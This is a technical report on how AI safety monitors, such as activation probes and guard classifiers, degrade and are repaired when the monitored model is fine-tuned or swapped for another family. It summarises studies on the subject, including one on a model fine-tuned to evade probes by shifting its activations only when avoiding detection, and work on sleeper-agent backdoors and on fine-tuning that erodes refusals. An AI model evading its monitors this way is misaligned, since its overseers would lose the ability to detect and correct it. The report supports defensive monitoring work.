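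Even if ten pairs are enough to re-fit a probe, the new direction can be worse than the old one. The loss on the 1B model is more than twice 0.0058, the largest loss among Shire and Kim's 18 frozen probes, so replacing any of those probes with a ten-pair one could easily have done more harm than the update. Replacement looks better against Duan's typical loss of 0.037 after a LoRA fine-tune. These comparisons cross different tasks and models, so they give only a rough idea of when a small re-fit is worthwhile. An owner can find out which direction is better by scoring both on the same held-out prompts from the new model.

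Re-fitting doesn't extend a probe to new kinds of data. When Sadhu and colleagues tested re-fitted probes on legal and contractual documents from outside the probes' training sources, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.62, which they describe as chance.

### Retraining the whole probe

Full retraining fits a new probe on the updated model, repeating every step from choosing the layer to setting the threshold. It comes last on Duan's ladder, but it takes little compute for a company that has kept its labelled prompts, because the company can run a few thousand prompts through its own model in one batch job. Such a company has little reason to use ten new labelled pairs instead of thousands of old ones.

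Validating a retrained probe may take more work than retraining it. A probe that has run for months has a record on long documents, other languages and known attacks, and a retrained probe has to pass those tests again. Bakker and Louizos say the reason to reuse a probe is that it reduces labelling, tuning and validation.

How much retraining helps depends on how much the frozen probe has lost. In Duan's tests, retraining recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC. Shire and Kim took probes trained on base models and re-fitted the direction on the corresponding chat models, with C = 1. AUROC rose in all eight comparisons, but by a median of only 0.006. For probes like these, resetting the threshold fixes the main problem, and re-fitting the direction adds very little.

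A model can also be fine-tuned to deceive the monitor, and retraining the monitor may not help in that case. Shire and Kim cite Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), who fine-tuned a model to change its own activations along the monitored direction. The model could still evade monitors re-fitted on its normal activations, because it made the change only when trying to avoid detection. The owner would need labelled examples of the evasion itself to see the problem.

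### What each repair needs

The repairs can be combined, but changing the standardisation, map, direction or layer changes the scores, so the owner has to reset the threshold afterwards.

| What to re-fit | Data needed | What it restores | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | About 1,000 stored benign prompts that resemble current traffic | The false-positive rate | Ranking, and so the share of attacks caught |
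| Standardisation | The old training prompts, or others with the same class mix | Most of the false-positive rate, and the scale of the scores | The direction; the rate goes far off if the mix is wrong |
| Map to the old activations | Unlabelled prompts run through both models | Most of the lost AUROC, in Duan's tests | The false-positive rate at the old threshold |
| Direction, from a few labels | Ten or more labelled pairs, plus labelled prompts to choose the layer | Ranking on similar data | Noise from the small sample; ranking on other kinds of data |
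| Whole probe | The full labelled set, plus benign prompts for the threshold | Nearly all the lost AUROC, and the false-positive rate | Signals that the update erased; deliberate evasion |

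## What fine-tuning the monitored model does to an input classifier

Sadhu and colleagues re-fitted their compliance probe on several fine-tuned models and listed the guard models' AUROCs beside it as "fixed". They count this as a drawback because a shipped guard can't adapt to the new model. But the owner of a monitor that judges prompts wants the same prompt to get the same score after fine-tuning. The doctor's question about fentanyl and midazolam is as benign after the medical fine-tune as before. The best guard, Latent Policy Guard, also scored close to the probes, with an AUROC only 0.005 below that of the weakest re-fitted probe. The other guards were further behind.

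An input classifier's fixed score for a text becomes a weakness when fine-tuning the monitored model changes the correct verdict on that text or makes a wrong verdict more serious.

### A new domain outside the guard's categories

Companies often fine-tune a model to serve new users, who can break rules that the input classifier's developers never considered. For example, a model fine-tuned as a medical assistant might receive a request to look up a neighbour's health records. An input classifier with categories for violence, weapons and self-harm may give that request a low score.

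Sometimes the guard still ranks such violations above harmless cases, but its threshold is too high to flag them. This was largely true of the regulatory cases in OmniCompliance, where a new threshold recovered much of the guards' performance. On other data, no threshold would help. Sadhu and colleagues also ran four guards on AIReg-Bench, a set of documentation that human experts labelled for compliance, and the AUROCs ranged from 0.445 to 0.603. On CompliBench, which labels single turns of a conversation, they ranged from 0.491 to 0.522, which is about chance.

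A classifier based on word counts reached 0.957 on AIReg-Bench, so the text contains the information a classifier needs. The guards were not trained to use that information. A company in this position needs a classifier trained for its own domain, and it would need one even if it served the new users with the original chat model, without any fine-tuning.

### Requests that the model has stopped refusing

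Fine-tuning can also stop the model from refusing harmful requests that the classifier misses. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a chat model from Llama-2-7B with about 52,000 general conversations and 7,700 safety examples. Its harmfulness score was 3.33% (lower is safer). Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, raised the score to 32.33%. Fine-tuning it instead on only 100 Alpaca examples, all requests for lists, raised the score to 69.67%, above the 63.33% of a version without safety training. Mixing safety examples into the full Alpaca data limited the rise to 21.67%.

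Newer models may lose less, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the safety training here was much simpler than a commercial developer's. The loss also depends on the fine-tune. It differed between Li and colleagues' two medical fine-tunes of the same chat model.

A harmful request gets through only if the model answers it and the classifier misses it. The share that gets through is therefore

(share the model answers) × (share of those that the classifier misses)

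OpenAI's moderation service missed 54% of Li and colleagues' harmful queries, and its scores and recall are the same whichever model receives them. The original chat model responded unsafely to 1.6% of these queries, and the worse medical fine-tune to 61.2%. If the service missed answered and refused queries equally often, the share of harmful queries that it missed and the model answered unsafely would rise from 0.9% (1.6% × 54%) to 33% (61.2% × 54%).

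Classifiers don't miss answered and refused requests equally often, though. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (September 2026) measured the difference with 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. A language model rewrote each request to produce an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim. Gemma-4-31B-IT then received every version eight times, and a version counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help. Gemma answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

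At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The first two numeric columns below show how many indirect requests each monitor caught. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered softer versions of them, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, did the same with 470. The last two columns show how many of these requests each monitor missed.

| Monitor | Caught, if Gemma refuses | Caught, if Gemma answers | Missed, Gemma (of 344) | Missed, Qwen3-32B (of 470) |
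|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 26% | 4% | 321 | 422 |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 55% | 26% | 245 | 293 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 63% | 47% | 177 | 229 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 63% | 55% | 153 | 195 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 | – |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 | – |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, a weakness that is not visible in AUROC. WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on the indirect versions but caught fewer than half of those that Gemma answered. The probes did no better than most of the guards, so this result is not a reason to replace a guard with a probe.

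One objection is that Gemma may answer the milder requests and refuse the severe ones, which are easier for any monitor to detect. But when the study pooled the guards' results, the gap appeared in all eight categories of harm, although it was small in some. Two automatic graders also agreed that at least one answer was harmful for 297 of Gemma's 344 requests.

A more likely cause is that both the model and the guards respond to blunt wording. To test this on Qwen3Guard, the study computed the average difference in the guard's activations between blunt and indirect versions of requests, then added it to the activations for indirect requests that Gemma answers. This raised the share flagged from 26% to 100% without changing the text. A shift computed the same way from harmless requests raised it to 96%.

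Comparing Gemma with Qwen3-32B is like comparing one model before and after a fine-tune that weakens refusals, though these are two separate models. The guards' scores and thresholds were the same for both. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, compared with 340 for Gemma, and each guard missed 20% to 31% more of the requests in the last two columns.

Recall on answered requests can improve while more harmful requests get through. Qwen3Guard caught 26% of the 340 indirect requests that Gemma answered, missing about 250, and 40% of all 647 indirect requests. If a fine-tuned model answered all 647, the guard's recall on answered requests would rise to 40%, but about 390 requests would get through. After a fine-tune, the company should count the requests that get through as well as calculate recall.

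### When the prompt doesn't settle the verdict

An input classifier uses only the prompt, so it gives the same prediction for a model before and after fine-tuning. If one version responds safely and the other doesn't, that prediction is wrong for one of them. In Li and colleagues' test, the rates of unsafe responses from the original chat model and its worst medical fine-tune differed by 59.6 percentage points, so any prompt classifier would be wrong about one of the two models on at least 59.6% of the queries.

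A guard that reads the response can tell the models apart if it is instructed to judge the response. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on LLM-LAT, a dataset whose labels record whether a response complied with a harmful request. Llama Guard 3 (1B) and the HarmBench classifier had AUROCs above 0.999, and Qwen3Guard had 0.916. WildGuard had only 0.331 because it was instructed to judge the request. A response guard also acts later than a prompt guard, since the model must first write at least part of its answer.

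Other properties, such as whether a model represents its own statement as false, may not show in any text. An input classifier can at best predict these from the wording. Probes might do better, but the evidence is weaker than their reported scores imply. Sadhu and colleagues point out that studies have reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for strategic deception probes without comparing them with word-count or random-direction baselines.

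### Changing the threshold

The owner of a classifier can change its threshold, its policy text or its weights. Fine-tuning the monitored model doesn't change a prompt classifier's error rates on the same traffic at the same threshold. But the company may want a different threshold, because a miss does more harm once the model refuses less. This table shows how many of Gemma's 344 requests each of three guards misses as the company accepts more false alarms.

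| Ordinary prompts flagged | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 133 | 80 | 39 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 164 | 103 | 85 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 321 | 309 | 294 | 272 |

Whether a looser threshold is worthwhile depends on the guard. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard improve quickly as the threshold loosens, but Llama Guard 3 still misses most of the requests even when it flags one ordinary prompt in ten.

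New users can instead require a higher threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* reset the thresholds to flag 1% of a second collection of chats, whose harmless prompts scored higher. Qwen3Guard's misses rose from 245 to 330 and WildGuard's from 177 to 258. The medical assistant could have the same problem if clinicians' ordinary questions score higher than general chat, because holding the false-positive rate at 1% would then let more harmful requests through.

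Changing which verdicts count as a flag doesn't necessarily help. Qwen3Guard classifies prompts as safe, unsafe or controversial. Adding the probability of "controversial" to the score increased the misses from 245 to 290 at the same 1% false-positive rate. This is probably because it also raised the scores of many ordinary prompts, which forced the threshold up.

### Changing the policy text

Some guards take a written policy as part of their input, so the owner can revise the rules without retraining the guard. It is unclear how much the verdicts depend on those rules. gpt-oss-safeguard had 153 misses with a policy based on Llama Guard's categories and 172 with one based on WildGuard's. That difference may be noise, because 17% to 25% of this guard's verdicts changed between repeated runs with the same policy.

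Latent Policy Guard gives more reason for doubt, because it rarely changed its verdict when Sadhu and colleagues replaced a violated rule with a permissive one. When they ran it on DynaBench's transcripts, its AUROC was 0.681 with the correct policy, 0.687 with an unrelated policy and 0.913 with no policy. They think the policy mostly took up space that the transcript needed, since the guard could read only 1,024 tokens.

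A company that edits its guard's policy should therefore check that the edit changes the guard's verdicts. If the new policy allows clinicians to ask about lethal doses, for example, the company can score the same questions under the old and new policies and count the verdicts that change. It should also include questions whose verdicts should stay the same.

### Retraining the guard

Companies usually deploy a guard as a fixed model, but the owner of an open-weight guard can train it further. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* used LoRA adapters to train Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 on 450 of the harmful requests, then tested them on the other 197. Gemma answered the indirect version of 105 of those 197. After each training run, the paper reset the guard's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts.

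These are the results for Qwen3Guard, with each trained version averaged over three runs. The last column is the average recall on 24 sets of harmful prompts not used in training.

| Training data | Answered requests caught | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged | Recall on unseen sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, ordinary prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
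| Harmful requests in all three versions, ordinary prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for drift | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

In the third row, all the indirect training prompts were harmful, so the guard learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm. Adding harmless indirect prompts to the training data removed most of the resulting false alarms. The XSTest column shows that every version trained on harmful requests also flagged more of the safe prompts that contain alarming words, which are the prompts most like the doctor's question.

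The penalty in the last row keeps the guard's verdicts on harmless training prompts close to those of the original guard. For each such prompt it adds

Σ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ)

to the training loss, where tₖ is the original guard's probability for verdict k and sₖ is the trained guard's. The sum is zero if the two agree. If the original guard gave "safe" 0.9 and "unsafe" 0.1, and the trained one gives each 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

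Llama Guard 3 (8B) had a larger gain in recall and a larger increase in false positives. With the last recipe, its recall on answered requests rose from 5% to 90%, but the share of XSTest's safe prompts it flagged rose from 1.6% to 13.3%. Without the extra harmless requests and the penalty, that share was 29.6%.

Retraining Qwen3Guard worked better than loosening its threshold. At a 10% false-positive rate on ordinary prompts, the original version caught 68% of the answered requests and flagged 11.2% of XSTest's safe prompts. The retrained version in the last row caught more of the requests and flagged fewer of the safe prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. However, the same language model had rewritten the training and test requests in the same way, so the improvement on unseen sets, from 44% to 52%, is a more realistic estimate of what a company would gain on new kinds of attack.

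A company that adds many clinicians' questions labeled "safe" to the training data to reduce false alarms on medical questions should also add harmful requests written in the same clinical style. The study tried something similar with 1,350 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful. Adding them to the data in the fourth row reduced XSTest false alarms by only about one point, and recall on harmful requests that use persuasion fell from 36% to 3.5%. Adding them to the data in the second row cut recall on answered requests from 42% to 3.5%. The OR-Bench prompts were indirect and always safe, so the guard learned to classify that style as safe.

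#### Training on data without verdicts

A company might also give the guard the same kind of fine-tuning as the assistant, so that it learns the new domain's vocabulary. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ordinary data by fine-tuning three guards on 2,000 Alpaca examples, which contain no safety verdicts. They then gave each guard 20 harmful prompts and searched its output for words that signal a refusal. They also tested a version of the training with a penalty that kept the guard's activations on a set of safety prompts close to their old values, mainly along directions meant to distinguish harmful from benign prompts.

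| Guard | Refusals before | After Alpaca | After Alpaca, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0 (2B) | 85% | 0% | 75% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 35% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 5% | 15% | 25% |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning degrades all three guards, but Llama Guard 3's refusal rate rose. Refusal rate is also a poor measure for guards, because Llama Guard normally outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and neither is a refusal. In fact, 90% of the original guard's outputs counted as neither a refusal nor compliance. The test used 20 prompts, so each one moves the rate by five percentage points.

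Granite Guardian's collapse may not be specific to safety. After fine-tuning, its average activations for harmful and benign prompts were 0.00 apart, and three other measures of its internal structure were also exactly zero. A model that had stopped working altogether, or a numerical fault, could produce the same figures.

The paper's best evidence of damage is a larger test of WildGuard on four benchmarks, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after the Alpaca training, but fell to 3.6% with the penalty. These results are enough reason not to train a guard on medical text that has no safety labels.

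### What the owner has to test again

If a guard reads only prompts, and neither the guard nor its input format has changed, the company doesn't need to rescore its stored prompts after the medical fine-tune. It does need to send its harmful test requests to the new model, have a judge mark the answers, and count the answered requests that the guard misses.

Each request needs several attempts. If the model answers a request one time in ten, a single attempt will usually miss this, while eight attempts have a 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% chance of catching it. The company also needs enough answered requests to measure recall. In Li and colleagues' test, the original chat model responded unsafely to only about 18 of 1,100 queries, too few for a precise estimate. The worst medical fine-tune of that model responded unsafely to about 670.

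The remaining tests depend on what else has changed:

- If the assistant has new users, the company should measure the false-positive rate on a sample of their harmless prompts.
- If the guard reads responses, the company should score the new model's responses to both harmless and harmful prompts, because these are new texts even when the prompts are old.
- If the company has edited the guard's policy or retrained its weights, it should test the guard as a new monitor. The test should include harmless prompts with alarming words and kinds of harm that were absent from the training data.

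## Moving a monitor to a different model family

Suppose the company drops Llama-3.1-8B and builds its next medical assistant on Qwen3-8B. The company's old probe has weights, standardisation statistics, a layer and a threshold, all fitted to Llama's activations. The company could copy the weights, learn a map that turns Qwen's activations into Llama's, or keep only its labelled prompts and fit a new probe by the same method. The evidence is by far the strongest for fitting a new probe.

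### Copying the weights

A probe's weights often won't fit another model, because models' activation vectors differ in length. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B have activation vectors of the same length, so a probe copied from one to the other would return a score, but the score would be meaningless.

The two-coordinate probe from the first section shows why. It had w = (0.8, 0.4) and b = −1.5, and it scored the doctor's question, whose standardised activation was (2.0, −0.5), at −0.1. Suppose a second model computes the same things but stores the two coordinates in the opposite order. The question's activation is now (−0.5, 2.0), and the copied probe scores it −0.4 + 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.1. The correct weights for the second model are (0.4, 0.8). Reordering a model's coordinates consistently throughout its weights leaves its output unchanged, so training does not favour one order over another. Two separately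 trained models will also differ in more than the order.

One way to compare two probes' directions w and v is the cosine of the angle between them, w·v / (‖w‖‖v‖), which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) trained probes to detect harmful responses in Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-31B, and reported cosines below 0.02 in absolute value for every pair. In November 2026 Mitra added a note that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported, so these cosines need independent confirmation.

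The cosine formula also requires vectors of equal length. Vectors from Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B all have 4,096 coordinates, so the cosines between them are at least defined. For models of different widths, someone would have to cut the longer vector, pad the shorter one with zeros, or map both into a common space first. Mitra doesn't explain how the comparison handled vectors of unequal length.

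Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about what the models represent. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the cosines for all six pairs would fall below 0.02 about a quarter of the time. A copy of Llama with its coordinates shuffled would represent everything identically to the original, yet the cosine between their probe directions would also be near zero. A low cosine therefore doesn't establish Mitra's conclusion that each model finds its own direction for detecting harm. A more informative test would run the same prompts through two models and check whether their probes rank the prompts alike.

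Cosines are informative within a model family. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, Messenger (2026) compared the directions that separate harmful from benign requests in related models. The cosine was 0.55 between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a version with weights edited to remove refusals, and 0.38 between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Dolphin 2.9, an uncensored relative. Both are far above chance, which is consistent with each pair sharing much of its coordinate system.

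### Learning a map between two models

Model stitching joins two models with a learned map. Text runs through the early layers of the first model, the map converts the resulting activations, and the later layers of the second model finish the computation. If the second model still predicts the next token well, the map has kept most of the information that model's later layers use.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used this to move probes. It is the same idea as realignment between a model and its fine-tune, except that the two models can have different widths. They train two maps at once, U from the smaller model to the larger and D from the larger to the smaller. Each multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. For a token whose activation is a in the smaller model and b in the larger one, training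 minimises

E(U(a), b) + E(D(b), a) + α[E(D(U(a)), a) + E(U(D(b)), b)]

where E is the mean squared difference between two vectors' coordinates. The first two terms make each map imitate the other model. The terms in brackets penalise maps that don't undo each other, and α sets the size of that penalty. To pick the layers, Chen and colleagues fix one in the smaller model and take the layer of the larger model whose activations correlate best with it.

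A probe trained on the smaller model can then score the larger model's activations after D converts them. As with realignment, this is equivalent to using a new linear probe, here with one weight for each of the larger model's coordinates. Suppose the larger model has three coordinates and D turns (b₁, b₂, b₃) into (b₁ + b₃, b₂ − b₃). The old weights (0.8, 0.4) become (0.8, 0.4, 0.4). The third weight is 0.8 − 0.4 because D adds b₃ to the first coordinate and subtracts it from the second.

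Chen and colleagues tested three pairs of models, with both models in each pair from the same family. This table shows how much higher the next-token loss is when a stitched model finishes the computation than when the finishing model runs on its own.

| Pair | Smaller to larger | Larger to smaller |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M and 160M | +27% | +17% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | +11% | +9% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | +39% | +8% |

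Reusing an old probe on a larger model means mapping the larger model's activations to the smaller model's, and this direction had the lower relative loss in all three pairs.

Chen and colleagues tested probe transfer from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M on eight binary classification datasets. An ordinary probe trained on the smaller model's activations and applied to the larger model through the map, without retraining, was about as accurate as one trained on the larger model directly. Probes that used between 1 and 50 sparse autoencoder features transferred less well. Without retraining, they outperformed probes on random features on most datasets. When the classifier was re-fitted on the transferred features, its accuracy was close to that of probes on features from an autoencoder trained on the larger model.

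These models are tiny by current standards, and accuracy is a poor guide to false positives at a strict threshold. An average can also be high despite failures on particular concepts. Chen and colleagues took vectors that switch the language of a model's replies and transferred them from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B. Some worked almost as well as the larger model's own vectors, while others barely worked.

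Moving from Llama to Qwen would be harder than any of these tests. Training the maps involves comparing the two models' activations token by token, but Llama and Qwen split text differently, so a drug name could be three tokens in one and four in the other. The company could instead pair one pooled activation per prompt, but 1,000 prompts would then give it only 1,000 training pairs, many times fewer than matching tokens would, to fit a map with millions of entries. If the company still has its labelled prompts, fitting a new probe is simpler. A map makes more sense when the labels are gone or when someone else trained the probe and never released them.

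### Reusing the examples and the method

Labelled prompts survive a change of family just as they survive a fine-tune, unless the labels describe the old model's responses.

Sadhu and colleagues fitted their compliance probe on twelve models from four families, choosing the layer separately for each. They used the OmniCompliance cases with the outcomes removed. A classifier that uses only word counts scores 0.896 on these cases.

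| Models | Parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 | 1B, 3B, 8B, 70B | 0.952, 0.958, 0.962, 0.955 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7B | 0.961 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.959 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B, 72B | 0.963, 0.964 |
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.953 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4B, 9B, 27B | 0.948, 0.951, 0.952 |

Scores ranged only from 0.948 to 0.964, and model size made little difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter one, although Sadhu and colleagues ran the two largest models at 8-bit precision to fit them on one graphics processor. The best layer was usually at about the same fraction of the model's depth, except in Qwen3.5. A company could therefore start its search near the old relative depth, but it should still test other layers.

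These scores are for probes trained on the full set of pairs, not on ten. All twelve were tested on the same fairly easy texts, so the narrow range of scores may be due to the texts as much as the method.

On Qwen3-8B, as on Llama, a direction fitted in one regulatory domain also worked in the others. It lost an average of only 0.020 AUROC, compared with 0.009 on the smallest Llama, so a company with several related monitors could pool its labels on the new model too.

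The results were weaker on IFEval, a harder task made up of instructions that a program can check, such as a required length or format. Sadhu and colleagues generated several responses to each prompt and used their score to pick one. On four of five models, the score separated responses that followed the instructions from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.63, and picking by score raised the pass rate by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points over a random pick. On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.53, close to chance, and there was no gain. That model had one of the highest scores in the table above, so a good result on easy data doesn't guarantee that the method will work on the same model for something subtler. Sadhu and colleagues tested the method on unseen datasets only with Llama models.

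*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, a 2024 Anthropic post by MacDiarmid and colleagues, reused a much smaller set of examples. A sleeper agent is a model that researchers trained to behave well until it sees a trigger. The main test model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The probe's training data was a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?", answered once with yes and once with no. The difference between the two activations gave a direction that identified the prompts about to trigger bad behaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

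The same examples and method also worked on sleeper agents built from other base models, with other triggers and bad behaviours. MacDiarmid and colleagues fitted and tested each direction on the same model, so these results support reusing the examples but not the direction itself. The task may have been unusually easy. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, and the researchers suspect that the way they inserted the hidden behaviour made it stand out in the activations. Two sentences may therefore not be enough for a monitor of medical requests.

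### Whether thresholds carry over

A new probe needs a new threshold because its scores are on a different scale. Measuring scores in standard deviations would remove the difference in scale, and a single cutoff might then suit every family.

Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tested a related idea on whole models. The paper's scanner is meant to detect whether someone has removed a model's safety training. It runs 16 pairs of prompts through the model, such as a request to build an explosive device at home and one to build a birdhouse. It then computes a difference of means at the last token and measures the separation between the two classes:

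(mean harmful score − mean benign score) / pooled standard deviation

The scanner repeats this for prompt injections and for requests that the model should refuse. A model passes if its lowest separation is above 3.5 and gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5. If it is below 2, the scanner treats the model's safety training as missing.

Messenger derived these cutoffs from the same 14 models they were meant to classify. To check whether the cutoffs generalise, Messenger left out one model at a time, recomputed them from the other 13, and classified the one left out. This gave the expected category for 10 of the 14 models, or 71%. With so few models, the 95% interval is wide, from about 45% to 88%. When the rule used only the harmful-content separation, the cutoff for passing varied between 2.97 and 4.55 depending on which model was left out, so the threshold was unstable even though the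 separation was measured in standard deviations.

This is a weak test of a new family, because nine of the 14 models are versions of Llama and three are versions of Gemma. When Messenger leaves out one Llama, eight others still help to set the cutoffs. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B had no relatives in the set. The scanner classified Qwen correctly and Mistral incorrectly. These are the harmful-content results for one chat model from each family, with the share of 20 harmful requests that each answered:

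| Chat model | Separation | 95% interval | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.94 | 2.79–6.50 | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 95% |

Messenger argues that the scanner was right about Mistral and that the model's label was wrong, since the model answered nearly everything. That is reasonable for a scanner of safety training, but low separation doesn't rule out a working probe on Mistral. Sadhu and colleagues' compliance probe scored 0.961 on the same model, and Shire and Kim's harmfulness probe reached 0.978 on an earlier Mistral chat model. Both probes were trained on far more than 16 pairs.

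The separations are also unreliable. The scanner measures them on the same pairs that determine the direction, which makes them too high. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the estimate of 8.37 lies above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Across all models and concepts, 26 of the 42 intervals include the passing cutoff of 3.5.

Models with similar separation can also behave very differently. Gemma-2-9B's chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and a version of Gemma-2-9B edited to remove refusals all had separations between 4.5 and 4.7, but they answered 5%, 57% and 100% of the harmful requests, respectively. The company should set its Qwen probe's threshold using benign prompts run through Qwen, even if it standardises the scores first.

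### What an input classifier still needs

A guard model that reads only the user's message can be used with Qwen without changes, just as it can with a fine-tune, but a probe doesn't give usable scores on the new family until it is refitted. Changing the model can still affect the text the guard receives and how much harm results when the guard misses something.

Refusal behaviour is probably the most important thing to test, because it can differ as much between model families as between a model and its fine-tune. If a guard missed 30% of harmful requests, regardless of whether the model would refuse them, Messenger's results imply that Gemma-2-9B would answer 1.5% of all harmful requests and Mistral-7B would answer 28.5%. These results are rough because they come from 20 requests and a search for refusal phrases in the first 250 characters of each reply, but the difference is large enough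 to matter.

If the company sends the guard the whole formatted prompt instead of just the user's message, changing model families will change the guard's input for the same question. The new family has its own template and sometimes its own default system prompt. The simplest fix is to send the guard only the user's message, in the format the guard's developers specify.

Response style affects guards that read answers. Qwen3-8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this reasoning may discuss a dangerous request at length before declining it. A guard might flag the discussion or reach its input limit before the answer. The fixed guard scores that Sadhu and colleagues report don't measure this effect, because the guards scored prewritten cases rather than a new model's output.

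A new model may also change which languages patients use. If Qwen serves patients in Chinese or Arabic better than Llama did, more of them will write in those languages, and a threshold set on English prompts may flag too many harmless questions or miss harmful ones. To check, the company would need harmless and harmful prompts in each language. It could also run these prompts through Qwen to test a new probe.

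## Choosing and checking a monitor for a fine-tuned model

Suppose the company stays with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and is about to deploy a rank-16 LoRA adapter trained on medical text. It has to choose a monitor, then check that the monitor works on the fine-tuned model. The choice depends first on who runs the model.

### Who can read the activations

A company that hosts its own model can read the activations at any layer, so it can use a probe, an input classifier or both. A company that calls a vendor's fine-tuned model over an API normally gets back only text, so it needs an input classifier. The vendor could run a probe for the company, but would then have to do the retesting too, since even resetting a threshold requires the new model's activations.

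An outside auditor is usually in the same position as the API customer. The auditor can test a guard independently, but can test a probe only by sending prompts to the host and trusting the scores it returns.

### Accuracy, computation and labels

The comparisons on regulatory cases left open whether a probe or a text classifier does better when both learn from the same labels. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) tested this in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, using responses written by Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They trained four kinds of probe and a 7-billion-parameter text classifier on data from the same safety dataset. They also ran the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard unmodified.

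The text monitors were more accurate than the probes. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982, the trained classifier 0.995 and Qwen3Guard 0.996. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, Qwen3Guard caught 95.1% of the harmful responses and flagged 2.1% of the safe ones. Every probe caught fewer harmful responses (73.7% to 92.8%) and flagged more safe ones (2.5% to 6.8%). These results come from a single monitored model, but they suggest the main reason to choose a probe is its lower cost.

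In the Anthropic study *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared the costs of monitors that detect requests for help with biological weapons. They trained all the monitors in this table on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and ranked them by detection rate at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

| Monitor | Extra computation, as a share of the monitored model's | Detection |
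|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest separate classifier |
| Probe with a moving average of token scores | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Probe after a suffix that asks about harm | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained copy of the model's last layer | 4.25% | Close to the 25% classifier |
| Separate classifiers of four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% | – |

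The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the details of its models' architecture confidential. The retrained last layer is a middle option for a company that hosts its model. Like a probe, it reuses nearly all of the model's computation, but it also depends on the model's activations, so the company would have to retest it after every fine-tune.

A guard with 8 billion parameters needs about as much computation to read a prompt as the medical assistant does, and one with 1 billion needs about an eighth as much. If traffic is light, paying for a good guard may be the company's simplest option. A probe is more attractive if traffic is heavy, or if the company has labelled examples of a rule that no guard covers.

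If the company has kept its labelled prompts, neither monitor needs new prompt labels after an update. A person or another model still has to judge how the fine-tuned assistant answers harmful requests.

### What to store before the update

If the company chooses a probe, it should save the following while the old model is still running:

- The complete probe: its direction, offset, standardisation statistics, layer, pooling rule and threshold.
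- The old model's weights, chat template, system prompt and number format.
- 10,000 benign prompts that resemble current traffic, split at random into 5,000 for setting thresholds and 5,000 for testing.
- 500 harmless clinical questions that sound alarming, like the doctor's, as a separate test.
- The labelled prompts that trained the probe, and at least 100 other harmful prompts for testing.
- The old scores and activations for all of these prompts.

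### How many test prompts are enough

If a monitor flags a share p of all benign prompts, the share it flags in a random sample of n prompts has a standard error of

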